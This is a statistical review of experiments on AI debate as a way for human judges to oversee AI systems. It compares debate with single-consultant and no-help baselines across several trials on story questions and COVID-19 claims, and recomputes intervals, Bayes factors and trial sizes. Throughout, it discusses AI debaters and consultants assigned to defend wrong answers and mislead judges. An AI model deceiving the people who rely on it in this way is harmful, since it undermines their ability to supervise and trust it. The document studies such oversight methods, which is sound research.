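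The 28-point difference is relevant to someone choosing between using AI debaters and letting people guess. But an organisation that already asks an AI system for advice would gain at most 10 points by adding an opponent, and less if its current adviser is right more than half of the time. Neither figure estimates what the 2022 experiments measured, which was how much arguments helped judges who already had the passage and snippets.

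The trial had no group of human judges who saw quotations without arguments. Khan and colleagues made that comparison with AI judges, who were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. In the single-turn study, human judges also did slightly better with snippets alone.

The 28-point estimate of debate's lead over no expert is less precise than a simple interval suggests. People can't judge a question afresh once they have seen it, so the no-expert group used a separate set of 24 questions, which judges answered after the main test had begun. A simple interval based on the 480 judgments puts the lead at 23 to 33 points. But judges without a transcript all see the same question and the same two answers, so a tempting wrong answer will mislead many of them. If unaided accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for the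 lead would be about 17 to 39 points. The interval for the unaided accuracy of 60% would be 49% to 71%, so the judges may have been guessing (own arithmetic, with a design effect of 2 for the debates). The lead over no expert is still clearly large.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with prior beliefs

A 2025 trial found that debate had almost the same lead over consultancy but a much smaller lead over no help. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual statements about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, argued three rounds as debater or consultant, with access to reliable and misleading web sources. Judges could ask questions. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus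 was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

Judges were right in 70.1% of 448 debates and 60.0% of 448 consultancies. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference, calculated for this report, is 3.8 to 16.3 points if sessions were independent, and 1.3 to 18.8 points if correlation between sessions doubled the variance (a design effect of 2).

Each judge also answered before hearing any argument. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates, a gain of about 7 points, compared with 28 points in the 2024 trial. In consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%, compared with a gain of 18 points in 2024. People have some knowledge of COVID-19 before the session begins, and a misleading consultant can talk them out of correct answers.

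The debate group started slightly ahead, and subtracting the earlier answers to account for this lowers the estimated advantage of debate to 8.3 points. The published shares of judges who changed their minds are detailed enough to recover the counts. These give an interval from 1.0 to 15.6 points, or from −2.1 to +18.6 with a design effect of 2 (own arithmetic).

The order of the sessions is a bigger problem than the width of the interval. All 68 judges did consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected. Their similar starting accuracy suggests they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but careful people may learn more from any discussion. An analyst could remove the effect of selection by using the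 team's released data to compare the 51 judges' debates with their own consultancies. Separating the effect of debate from the effect of practice would take a new experiment with a random order.

The researchers emphasise in their abstract that debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs most. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for these judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These leads differ by 10.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +22.8 (own arithmetic), and the researchers' test of the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). For the sceptics' 4.7 points, the caption of the main chart gives p < 0.01, while the text gives p = 0.2. The counts support the text's finding that this lead was not significant.

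### Advisers who are usually right

In the COVID-19 trial, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If judges had trusted consultants to the same degree, consultants would have needed to be right about 70% of the time to match debate (own arithmetic). In the 2023 experiment, they would have needed to be right nearly 90% of the time.

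Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a related method in *Confirmation bias*, with an adviser above that 70% mark. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually right but not always. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the other half went straight to the chat. The arguments gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

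This is what we would expect from the COVID-19 figures. Hearing both sides protects people from a wrong adviser, which matters less when the adviser is rarely wrong. But the questions and participants were different, so the match could be a coincidence. The table below leaves out this experiment because it was not a debate, since neither argument answered the other.

Its null result also needs the same check as those of 2022. Recchia and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between participants' accuracy and the model's. But the minimum detectable effect between two groups of 96 people, with one score per person, is about 0.4 standard deviations (own arithmetic), so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the arguments.

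### Debates without a hidden text

In the experiments on stories and COVID-19, debaters had sources that judges could not see. Carro and colleagues instead relied on the difference in knowledge between an AI system and a member of the public, which is closer to the original purpose of debate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For supersonic passenger aircraft, for example, judges had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Each participant judged only one session, so no judge's habits could affect several answers.

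Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. In their trial, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while in consultancies it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is much less clear. The smallest whole numbers of judges that fit the percentages are 92 in debates and 80 in consultancies. After the sessions, judges in debates were 8.9 points more accurate than judges in consultancies, with an interval from −6.0 to +23.8 (own arithmetic). The data are compatible with no advantage for debate, with the 10-point advantage found earlier, and with a 20-point advantage.

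Most of the apparent difference between the methods comes from the starting points. The debate group began 10 points below the consultancy group, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Guessers who scored 41% through bad luck would be expected to score about 50% if they guessed again, which could explain part of the 16-point improvement. Accuracy after the debate has an interval from 47% to 68% (own arithmetic), so even the final answers can't be clearly distinguished from guessing.

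Another experiment tested whether judges could apply what they had learned to a related question about the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and Carro and colleagues write that the benefit transfers, although they report p = 1.0. A change from 45 to 52 correct answers out of 89 would give a lower p-value in an ordinary test, so they probably corrected for multiple comparisons. Even without a correction, the change is too small for this sample to show that the benefit transfers.

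Elasky and colleagues used only AI models as judges, so their 2026 experiments provide no estimate for human judges.

### The estimates compared

The 2024 trial confirms the 2023 estimate with a narrower interval. The COVID-19 trial gives a similar figure, but the order of sessions and the selection of judges may account for part of it. Carro and colleagues' trial is too small to confirm or contradict the estimate. Debate's leads over consultancy, of about 10, 10 and 9 points, are closer together than one would expect from their standard errors. Some of that agreement must be luck, and a repeat of any of these trials could easily produce a noticeably different figure.

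All intervals in the table are this report's calculations. The first interval column assumes that judgments are independent, and the second assumes a design effect of 2, which is probably too low for the no-expert comparison. The separate estimates for static and interactive sessions are inferred from their p-values. The interval for Carro and colleagues' before-and-after comparison assumes that 29 of the 92 judges changed their answers, and the interval for related questions assumes that the two answers are independent.

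| Trial | Judges | Judgments | Baseline for debate | Effect (points) | 95% interval | With design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, all sessions | 21 | 953 | Consultancy | +10 | 5.3 to 14.7 | 3.3 to 16.7 |
| Khan and colleagues, static | 21 | about 477 | Consultancy | +11.4 | 4.6 to 18.2 | 1.8 to 21.0 |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive | 21 | about 477 | Consultancy | +6.5 | 0.1 to 12.9 | −2.6 to +15.6 |
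| Khan and colleagues | about 21 | about 957 | No expert | +28 | 22.7 to 33.3 | 20.6 to 35.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 68 (51 in debates) | 896 | Consultancy | +10.0 | 3.8 to 16.3 | 1.3 to 18.8 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream beliefs | 34 (fewer in debates) | 459 | Consultancy | +15.2 | 6.5 to 23.9 | 2.9 to 27.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 34 (fewer in debates) | 437 | Consultancy | +4.7 | −4.1 to +13.6 | −7.8 to +17.2 |
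| Rahman and colleagues | 51 | 448, before and after | Judges' own earlier answers | +6.9 | 2.2 to 11.6 | 0.3 to 13.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 (51 in debates) | 896, before and after | Change in accuracy with consultancy | +8.3 | 1.0 to 15.6 | −2.1 to +18.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 | 172 | Consultancy | +8.9 | −6.0 to +23.8 | −12.2 to +29.9 |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 | 92, before and after | Judges' own earlier answers | +16.3 | 5.3 to 27.3 | 0.8 to 31.8 |
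| Carro and colleagues, related question | 89 | 89, before and after | Judges' own earlier answers | +7.9 | −6.7 to +22.5 | −12.8 to +28.5 |

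## Whether the null and positive results contradict each other

The 2022 experiments found no significant benefit from arguments and the 2023 experiment found a significant one, but these results don't necessarily contradict each other. Gelman and Stern pointed out in 2006 that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may itself be far from significant. For example, if two estimates each have a standard error of 5 points, an estimate of 10 points is significant and an estimate of 5 points is not. But the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of about 7, which chance could easily produce. An analyst has to test that difference to find out whether two studies disagree.

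### Testing the gap

For two separate studies, the standard error of the gap is:

SE of the gap = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

In 2023, debate led consultancy by 10.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.3. In the 2022 single-turn study, adding arguments to snippets lowered accuracy by 2.65 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 assuming a design effect of 2. The gap between these two effects is 13.1 points, or 2.4 standard errors (p = 0.02). If we instead compare arguments with snippets to the passage alone, the 2022 estimate is +3.4 points and the gap shrinks to 7.1 points, or 1.3 standard errors (p = 0.20).

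The table adds the two-turn study and the larger 2024 trial. All its figures are this report's own calculations, which assume a design effect of 2 for the single-turn study and the 2024 trial, independent sessions for the 2023 study, and a spread of 10 points between judges in the two-turn study.

| Later result | 2022 result | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
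| 2023, debate minus consultancy | Single-turn, PSA minus PS | 13.1 | 2.3 to 23.9 | 2.4 |
| 2023, debate minus consultancy | Single-turn, PSA minus P | 7.1 | −3.8 to +17.9 | 1.3 |
| 2023, debate minus consultancy | Two-turn, PSA minus PS | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.9 | 2.0 |
| 2024, debate minus consultancy | Single-turn, PSA minus PS | 12.7 | 5.5 to 19.8 | 3.4 |
| 2024, debate minus consultancy | Single-turn, PSA minus P | 6.6 | −0.6 to +13.8 | 1.8 |

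Both single-turn values depend on the weights assumed for the three kinds of question in Parrish and colleagues' appendix table. Other weights would put the first gap between 2.3 and 2.5 standard errors and the second between 1.1 and 1.5. The released judgments would give exact values but barely improve the test's precision, because about 94% of the variance of the first gap comes from the 2023 study. Uncertainty in that study matters more, since a design effect of only 1.5 for its sessions would reduce the first gap to 1.96 standard errors, the edge of significance (own arithmetic).

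With the 2024 trial in place of the 2023 one, the gap to PSA minus PS is too large to put down to chance. The studies look more compatible in the rows with PSA minus P. But the estimates don't measure the same thing, so neither set of rows shows whether the studies disagree.

### What the judge has in each comparison

| Comparison | Studies | The judge in the first condition has | The judge in the second condition has | Estimate |
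|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA minus PS | Single-turn, two-turn | The story for a limited time, snippets and arguments for both answers | The story for the same time, snippets for both answers | −2.65, −1.7 |
| PSA minus P | Single-turn | The story for 90 seconds, snippets and arguments for both answers | The story for 90 seconds | +3.4 |
| Debate minus consultancy | 2023, 2024 | No story, arguments and quotations from two opposing experts | No story, arguments and quotations from one expert, who is wrong half of the time | +10.5, +10 |
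| Debate minus no expert | 2024 | No story, arguments and quotations from two opposing experts | The question and the two answers | +28 |

The 2022 experiments mainly asked what arguments add for someone who already has the best evidence for each answer and can search the story. The later experiments asked whether two opposing experts are better than one unreliable expert, or than nothing. A simple decomposition shows how the answers can differ without conflict:

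debate − consultancy = (debate − quotations for both sides) + (quotations for both sides − consultancy)

PSA minus PS in the 2022 studies corresponds to the first bracket, although the 2022 judges could also open the story. The later studies measured the sum of the two brackets. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges who can't see the story would score 74% with a consultant, 84% with quotations chosen by both sides, and 84% with a full debate. Debate would then lead consultancy by 10 points even though the arguments added nothing to the quotations, and the null and positive results would both be correct.

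There is some evidence that the second bracket is large. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong judgments in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of the mistakes in their consultancies. Judges in the 2022 PS condition didn't have this problem, because a writer for each side had already picked out the snippets. The 2022 baseline had therefore removed what seems to be consultancy's main weakness before any argument appeared.

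In 2023, judges did worse with human consultants than with debates, even though consultants revealed more of the story on average (5.8%, compared with 3.5% in debates). The amount of quotation therefore can't explain the difference. A consultancy, unlike a debate, includes no evidence chosen by the other side.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used an AI judge to compare consultancy, debate and two formats in between. They trained a small language model to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on the human judgments from the 2023 and 2024 experiments. It was right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Its accuracy was 72% when it rated a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the ratings, and 75%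 when it read both consultants side by side, though neither had seen what the other wrote. In a debate, where each side could reply, its accuracy was 77%.

So about 7 of the 9 points came from hearing both sides, and at most 2 from letting them answer each other. Even those 2 points are uncertain. With 433 questions, comparing two separate sets of answers would give a standard error of about 2.9 points (own arithmetic). The real figure is smaller because the test used the same questions for several versions of the debaters. The debaters had also trained against opponents and the consultants had not, so the 2-point difference mixes the effect of replies with the effect of training.

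The two writers in the single-turn study worked independently, so its PSA condition resembles Arnesen and colleagues' side-by-side consultants more than it resembles a debate. No human experiment has compared that arrangement with a single consultant. If human judges behave like Arnesen and colleagues' AI judge, the 2022 arguments might have produced a positive result in a test where judges could not read the story, with accuracy several points higher than with a single consultant.

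The first bracket is harder to estimate for judges who can't see the story. Khan and colleagues' AI judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because the debater with the wrong answer could then make things up. Of the 16 human judges in the same project who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In the single-turn study, judges who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than the rest, but those who reported reading the arguments were not. Self-reports are weak evidence, but these agree with the AI results. It is quite possible that arguments add little to well-chosen quotations even when the judge has no story to search.

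### Longer debates

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why they found a benefit and the 2022 experiments didn't: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges knew much less than the debaters because they hadn't seen the story. But their consultancies shared all three features, so debate's 10-point lead over consultancy can't show what any of them contributed.

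They argue that length matters partly because debaters who always expect another round have more reason not to lie. In the 2022 experiments, the writers knew when the exchange would end. The 2023 debates also gave judges far more argument to read, with about as much evidence. The average debate in 2023 ran 2.7 rounds at about 1,320 characters per round, which comes to roughly 2,600 characters of argument and 1,000 of quotation. A judge in the single-turn study saw at most 1,000 characters of argument and, on average, up to 1,200 of snippets (own arithmetic).

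The two-turn study provides the only direct human evidence on adding a round. Its replies added between 0.0 and 0.2 points, with a margin of error of perhaps 5 points. The 2023 data can't isolate the effect of another round, because the judges decided when to stop. Debates on easy questions end early, so comparing short debates with long ones would mostly compare easy questions with hard ones.

Two experiments with AI judges varied the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions. In debates, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. Their strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, stayed about equally accurate as rounds were added, while a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became clearly less accurate after the second. In consultancies, accuracy rose with more rounds, perhaps because the judge kept asking questions and became less inclined to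 agree with the consultant. Longer sessions therefore reduced debate's lead. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate debaters for one-turn debates and found that their judge was as accurate with one turn as with two.

This evidence comes from models and may not carry over to people. Arnesen and colleagues say they can't tell whether their debaters failed to refute each other or the judge didn't benefit from the refutations. Stronger debaters might have made better use of a second turn. In Khan and colleagues' survey, none of the 16 human judges said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% would have liked more than three rounds.

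The two AI experiments didn't test the incentive either. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, and their debaters didn't learn from one debate to the next, so they couldn't learn to be more honest from the threat of another round. The evidence counts against the idea that more text from each side makes judges more accurate, but we can infer much less from it about whether an uncertain ending makes debaters more truthful.

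### Questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues added questions from the judge after trying debates without them. In those pilots, the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters weren't always sure whether they had answered a point, and an opponent could draw them into repeating an argument. Judges were sometimes confused about something basic that neither side addressed. The debates also tended to end too early because the honest debater thought the case was already clear. These observations make it plausible that questions help, but the researchers don't report how accurate the judges were in the pilots, and the first participants were the researchers themselves.

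In the 2024 trial, human judges were equally accurate in debates with and without their own questions. With about 238 judgments of each kind, the 95% interval for the effect of questions extends about 6 points either way, or 8 with a design effect of 2 (own arithmetic). Questions could still add 4 or 5 points, but they probably couldn't explain a 13-point gap alone.

Human debaters may respond to questions better than GPT-4-Turbo did. In 2023 the debaters could also see the judge's probabilities after each round, so they knew which points had failed to persuade. The 2024 result might therefore underestimate how much interaction helps. But interaction would also help judges question consultants, and Michael and colleagues say that it makes consultancy a stronger baseline. It could raise accuracy under both methods and leave debate's lead over consultancy unchanged.

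### A wider gap in knowledge

The third explanation is that the 2022 judges didn't need the arguments because they could open the story. Michael and colleagues' 90-second figure is too low for the two-turn study, where judges had 5 minutes per judgment. This strengthens their explanation, because those judges depended on the arguments even less than the paper implies.

The human results fit this explanation well. In the single-turn study, arguments and snippets together raised accuracy from about 67% to 71%. If accuracy can't go much above 90% on these questions, that gain closed about 15% of the remaining gap. In the 2024 trial, debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88%, closing about 86% of the gap to the 92.5% limit that Michael and colleagues estimated for similar questions (own arithmetic). In the COVID-19 trial, where judges had some knowledge and some firm beliefs, the gain was about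 7 points. The three studies used different tasks and judges, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Khan and colleagues found a related pattern with AI models before they settled on hidden stories. They had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, where the debaters and judge had the same knowledge. On nine of the ten, GPT-4 gave worse answers after judging a debate than it did without one. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not improve with debates between GPT-4 debaters. They found a benefit only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Their explanation is that a judge with its own knowledge can disregard the debate. Nearly a quarter of the surveyed judges in the single-turn study similarly ignored the arguments.

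The unpublished accuracies from the pilot for the two-turn study may be the best existing test of this explanation. Judges in the pilot answered each question first without the story and then with it. Comparing the effect of the arguments before and after judges saw the story would show whether the same arguments help more when the judge can't check them.

A wider knowledge gap explains why debate should have a larger advantage over no help. It doesn't by itself explain debate's lead over consultancy, because both groups of judges were equally ignorant. The consultant's unreliability explains that lead at least as well.

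### Too many changes at once

After reading the arguments from their two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues also suspected that questions of interpretation, such as those about the mood of the story, made debate especially difficult. Both answers to these questions could be defended. On other questions, one answer was plainly false, and the writer defending it was at a clear disadvantage. The later experiments kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which should have removed many of the interpretive ones. If so, part of the improvement came from better questions.

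The table lists the main differences between the four experiments on QuALITY.

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Khan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 13 selected freelancers | 19 debaters and researchers | 21 selected annotators |
| Arguers | 14 freelance writers | The same arguments, with replies by new writers | The same 19 people | GPT-4-Turbo |
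| Access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | None | None |
| Exchange | One argument each | One argument and one reply each | Until the judge stops | Three rounds |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes | In half of the sessions |
| Unanimous untimed readers required | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline | Snippets, or the story alone | Snippets | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no expert |

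All seven rows changed between 2022 and 2023, so comparing the two groups of results can't separate the effects of those changes, however precise each result is. A much larger version of the 2023 experiment would measure debate's lead over consultancy more accurately, but it wouldn't show why the 2023 results differ from the 2022 results.

The 2024 trial narrows the list of possible causes a little. Its static debates had a fixed length and no questions from the human judge, and debate still clearly beat consultancy. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without open-ended length, interaction with the judge or human debaters. Access to the story, the baseline, the choice of questions and the presence of a third round remain possible causes. The COVID-19 trial found a similar lead without using QuALITY questions, which makes the choice of questions a less likely cause, though the order of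 its sessions weakens that inference.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A factorial experiment varies several features independently, so that every combination occurs. Here the two most important features are what the judge can read and what help the judge gets. Half of the judgments would come with 5 minutes of access to the story and half without it. Within each half, the judge would get one of four kinds of help:

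- quotations chosen by both sides, without arguments
- a single expert, who defends the wrong answer half of the time
- one independent argument for each answer, with the same quotations
- a debate that starts with those arguments and continues with replies

That makes eight combinations. AI debaters could write all the transcripts in advance, so that every judge of a question sees the same arguments. Each question would appear in all eight combinations, with a different judge each time. Each judge would work under all eight in random order, on a different story each time.

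The explanations predict different results. If the knowledge gap explains the difference, debate should beat quotations when judges can't see the story, and the advantage should shrink or vanish when they can. If the baseline explains it, debate should beat the single expert but not the quotations, whether or not judges can see the story. If replies matter, debate should beat the independent arguments. More than one explanation could be true, and the design would show how much each contributes.

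The central quantity is how much larger debate's advantage over quotations is without the story than with it. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability takes about 500 judgments in each combination, or 4,000 in total, if accuracy is around 80% and judgments are independent. The single-turn study collected more than three times as many. Khan and colleagues found 200 usable questions when only one could come from each story, so 100 judges could answer 40 questions each. If the difference varied with a standard deviation of 15 points between judges and 20 points between questions, the minimum detectable effect would rise to about 11.5 points (own arithmetic). Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many judgments as detecting a 10-point one, even if they were independent.

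Testing questions from the judge would require live debaters, and testing an open-ended format would require debaters who learn from losing. Researchers could test each in a separate experiment once they know whether the story or the baseline accounts for most of the difference between the null and positive results.

A smaller experiment could reuse the single-turn study's public arguments and snippets. New judges could answer the same questions without the story, half with arguments and half with snippets only. The selected judges in the two-turn pilot typically needed 73 seconds for a first judgment without the story. At that pace, the 2,500 or so independent judgments needed to detect a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 50 hours (own arithmetic).

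## How far the 2022 results should have lowered confidence in debate

Until an experiment separates these causes, readers have to interpret the 2022 results as they stand. How far a result should change a belief depends on how well that belief predicted it, compared with its rivals. Someone who expected arguments to add 10 points in the single-turn study should have given up that expectation, while someone who expected 3 points had much less reason to.

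### Comparing two predictions

The Bayes factor puts a number on this comparison:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if arguments have no effect ÷ probability of the data if they help as predicted

Multiplying the odds that someone gave to "no effect" before the study by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

In the single-turn study, accuracy was about 2.7 points lower with arguments and snippets than with snippets alone. The example uses a standard error of 1.5 points, slightly larger than a design effect of 2 implies. If arguments have no effect, estimates are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the probability density at −2.7 is 0.0526.

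The rival hypothesis is that arguments add about 10 points in this set-up, with a standard deviation of 3 because nobody could predict the benefit exactly. Combining this with the sampling error of 1.5 gives a standard deviation of √(3² + 1.5²), or 3.35. A curve centred on 10 with that standard deviation has a height of 0.0000917 at the observed result of −2.7. The no-effect curve has a height of 0.0526 there, so the result is about 570 times as likely under no effect as under the rival hypothesis. If the rival hypothesis is instead a benefit of about 3 points, with the same uncertainty, its curve has a height of 0.0281 and the result is only 1.9 times as likely under no effect.

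Suppose someone was 80% confident in one of these predictions and 20% confident that debate had no effect. After the study, their confidence in the prediction should fall to under 1% if they had predicted 10 points, but only to 68% if they had predicted 3 (my calculation).

The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of no effect under different assumptions. The figures were calculated for this report, using normal distributions throughout. A standard error of 1.0 corresponds roughly to independent judgments, and one of 2.0 roughly to a design effect of 4.

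| Predicted benefit | Standard error 1.0 | Standard error 1.5 | Standard error 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, spread 3 | 260 | 570 | 360 |
| 10 points, spread 5 | 3.0 | 13 | 17 |
| 5 points, spread 3 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 3 points, spread 3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 points, spread 3, harm ruled out | 28 | 13 | 7.5 |
| 3 points, spread 1 | 120 | 35 | 12 |

The spread of the prediction matters more than the standard error. A believer who predicted 10 points with a spread of 5 gave more probability to effects near zero, so the evidence against that prediction is 13 to 1 instead of 570 to 1. A wide spread also weakens the evidence against the 3-point prediction. With a spread of 3, that prediction includes a 16% chance that arguments make judges worse, which fits the negative estimate. If the standard error is 1.0, the data are even 2.4 times as likely under this prediction as under no effect.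 A believer in debate could hardly claim that as support, since it happens only because the estimate is then too far below zero to fit "no effect" well.

Using judges with only the passage as the baseline reverses one of the verdicts. Judges with snippets and arguments did about 3.4 points better than that baseline. With the same standard error of 1.5, this estimate favours the 3-point prediction over no effect by about 6 to 1, but hardly distinguishes a 10-point benefit from none (own arithmetic).

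The two-turn study supports similar conclusions, but more weakly. With a spread of 10 points between judges, its average estimate of −1.7 favours no effect over the 10-point prediction by about 70 to 1 and over the 3-point prediction by 2.4 to 1 (own arithmetic). Multiplying these ratios by the single-turn ones would overstate the evidence, because the two-turn study reused the single-turn study's questions and arguments.

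### What a believer should have predicted

All these hypotheses are about short written arguments for judges who could skim the passage. Someone can believe debate is a good way to supervise AI systems and still expect it to help little under those conditions.

Suppose a believer in debate gave a probability q to the 10-point benefit in this set-up and otherwise expected no effect, while a sceptic expected no effect in any case. The Bayes factor in the sceptic's favour is then:

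Bayes factor = 1 / (1 − q + q/570)

The Bayes factor against debate can't exceed 1/(1 − q), however strongly the data count against a 10-point benefit. At that limit, someone who started out 50% confident in debate should drop to 44% if q was 20%, to 33% if it was 50%, and to 9% if it was 90% (own arithmetic). The dispute over the 2022 results is therefore mostly about q, and more judgments of the same kind would not have settled it.

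Neither 2022 paper states a predicted effect, so readers have to infer a reasonable q from what the researchers wrote. Some of it suggests a high value, because they were trying to give debate a good chance. In the introduction to the single-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues write that debate may be most useful when people can't readily find the right answer themselves, such as when a text is long and takes significant time to read. Bowman explained that the group used skilled human writers because language models were still poor with long texts, so human arguments would be a better test of whether the approach was promising.

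Other comments suggest a lower value. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments with human participants, wrote under Bowman's post that she had tried debate on questions about a short story and did not expect it to work robustly there. Debaters often couldn't explain why they thought a passage implied something. When the evidence consisted of many weak hints, the honest side had to estimate how much each one added. She guessed that the problem with the New York University experiment was instead that the debates were too shallow.

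Given these comments, a q between 20% and 50% seems reasonable, which would make the single-turn result a modest reason to doubt debate in general. Bowman called it a "very slight update", which matches a q of 20% or less. But he wrote this after seeing the result, when it is easy to believe one never expected much.

### A failed idea or a failed implementation

An experiment on debate also tests whether the writers argued well, whether the judges paid attention and whether the questions suited the method. A null result can therefore mean that debate doesn't work or that the researchers didn't implement it properly.

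People who blame the implementation can argue that the 2022 experiments did not always allow the rebuttals that are supposed to expose lies. Nobody could reply to a lie in the first experiment, or to one told in the last turn of the second. Judges could also search the story themselves, so they depended less on the debaters than someone supervising a more capable AI system would. Both believers in debate and sceptics could have expected a null result under these conditions, in which case the result is weak evidence for either view. Michael and colleagues likewise attribute the earlier null results to the implementation, citing short debates, silent judges and a small gap in knowledge.

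Part of that explanation deserves more weight than one invented afterwards, because it came before the positive result. In the discussion of the single-turn study, Bowman wrote that one turn required an extremely careful judge, and that a debate of several turns would probably require less care, particularly if the judge could help to steer it. Judges could not steer the debates in the two-turn study, but they could in 2023.

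The opposite view is that supporters can protect any idea by adding a condition after each failure. After the first null result, the explanation was that the debates lacked replies. When adding replies produced a second null result, Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones. When GPT-4's debates did no better than its consultancies in 2023, Michael and colleagues wrote that current models might not yet argue or deceive well enough, or that their prompts might need more work. Each explanation is plausible, but if every null result has one and every positive result counts in debate's favour, confidence in debate can only rise.

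The two-turn study is the best evidence for this objection because it tested the same group's explanation for the first null. The researchers also checked the quality of the arguments, selected their judges and gave them more time. These steps make it less likely that the null came from poor implementation, and so somewhat more likely that it reflects a problem with debate itself.

Before the second null result, Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, wrote under Bowman's post that he strongly suspected multi-turn debates could handle these questions, and that it would be "a pretty significant update" if they couldn't. He added that the debates might have to become quite complicated. He probably had more than one reply per side in mind, but he didn't say how many turns would be needed, so nobody can tell whether the two-turn study tested his prediction.

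A reader who discounts the 2022 null results because the honest debaters couldn't do their best should also discount the positive 2023 result from Michael and colleagues, because the dishonest debaters may not have done their best either. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that these debaters may have missed strategies that would have fooled the judges. If so, the judges' 84% accuracy is partly due to how poorly the dishonest side argued.

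I think the objection is right about how to treat explanations, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. An untested explanation for a null result leaves q uncertain and should not restore all the confidence that the result took away. The two-turn study should have lowered confidence in debate somewhat more than its imprecise estimate suggests, because it removed the most obvious explanation for the first null. The study still left open whether debate helps judges who can't see the source.

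### How later papers describe the nulls

Later papers often include an explanation in their description of the 2022 results. Carro and colleagues write that "short debates without full information access" failed to improve accuracy, which presents two possible causes as if they were established. Arnesen and colleagues list the studies among work that identified problems with "certain debate protocols", which assumes the protocol was at fault. They then repeat the reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for their different result.

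*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes the two studies more neutrally, as initial experiments that "failed to significantly improve judge accuracy", and gives no cause. None of these descriptions includes a confidence interval, so readers can't tell that the first study ruled out a benefit of more than 1 or 2 points from the arguments, while the second could have missed a benefit of 4 points.

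### The size of a decisive trial

A trial is decisive if either outcome would change the minds of people who disagree. It therefore has to be large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit if there is one and to exclude it if there isn't. The number of independent judgments needed for each method is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies under the two methods. This formula gives the earlier figures of about 256 for a rise from 74% to 84% (7.85 × 0.327/0.01) and about 1,120 for a rise from 74% to 79%.

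Each human debate or consultancy is again assumed to take two person-hours. "Exclude" means that, if debate adds nothing, the upper end of the 95% interval has an 80% chance of falling below the stated benefit. All figures are this report's own calculations, with hours rounded.

| Aim | Independent judgments per method | Total person-hours | Person-hours with design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 74% to 84% | 256 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
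| Exclude a 10-point benefit | 302 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Detect a rise from 74% to 79% | 1,120 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Exclude a 5-point benefit | 1,210 | 4,800 | 9,700 |

Detecting a 5-point difference with a design effect of 2 would take about 4,480 sessions, 18 times as many as the 2023 human debates and consultancies combined. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to go from their first pilots to final results. AI debaters would make the larger trial feasible. If judges took 10 minutes per transcript, judging would take about 750 hours instead of 9,000 (own arithmetic). However, the result would then apply to those AI debaters rather than to skilled people.

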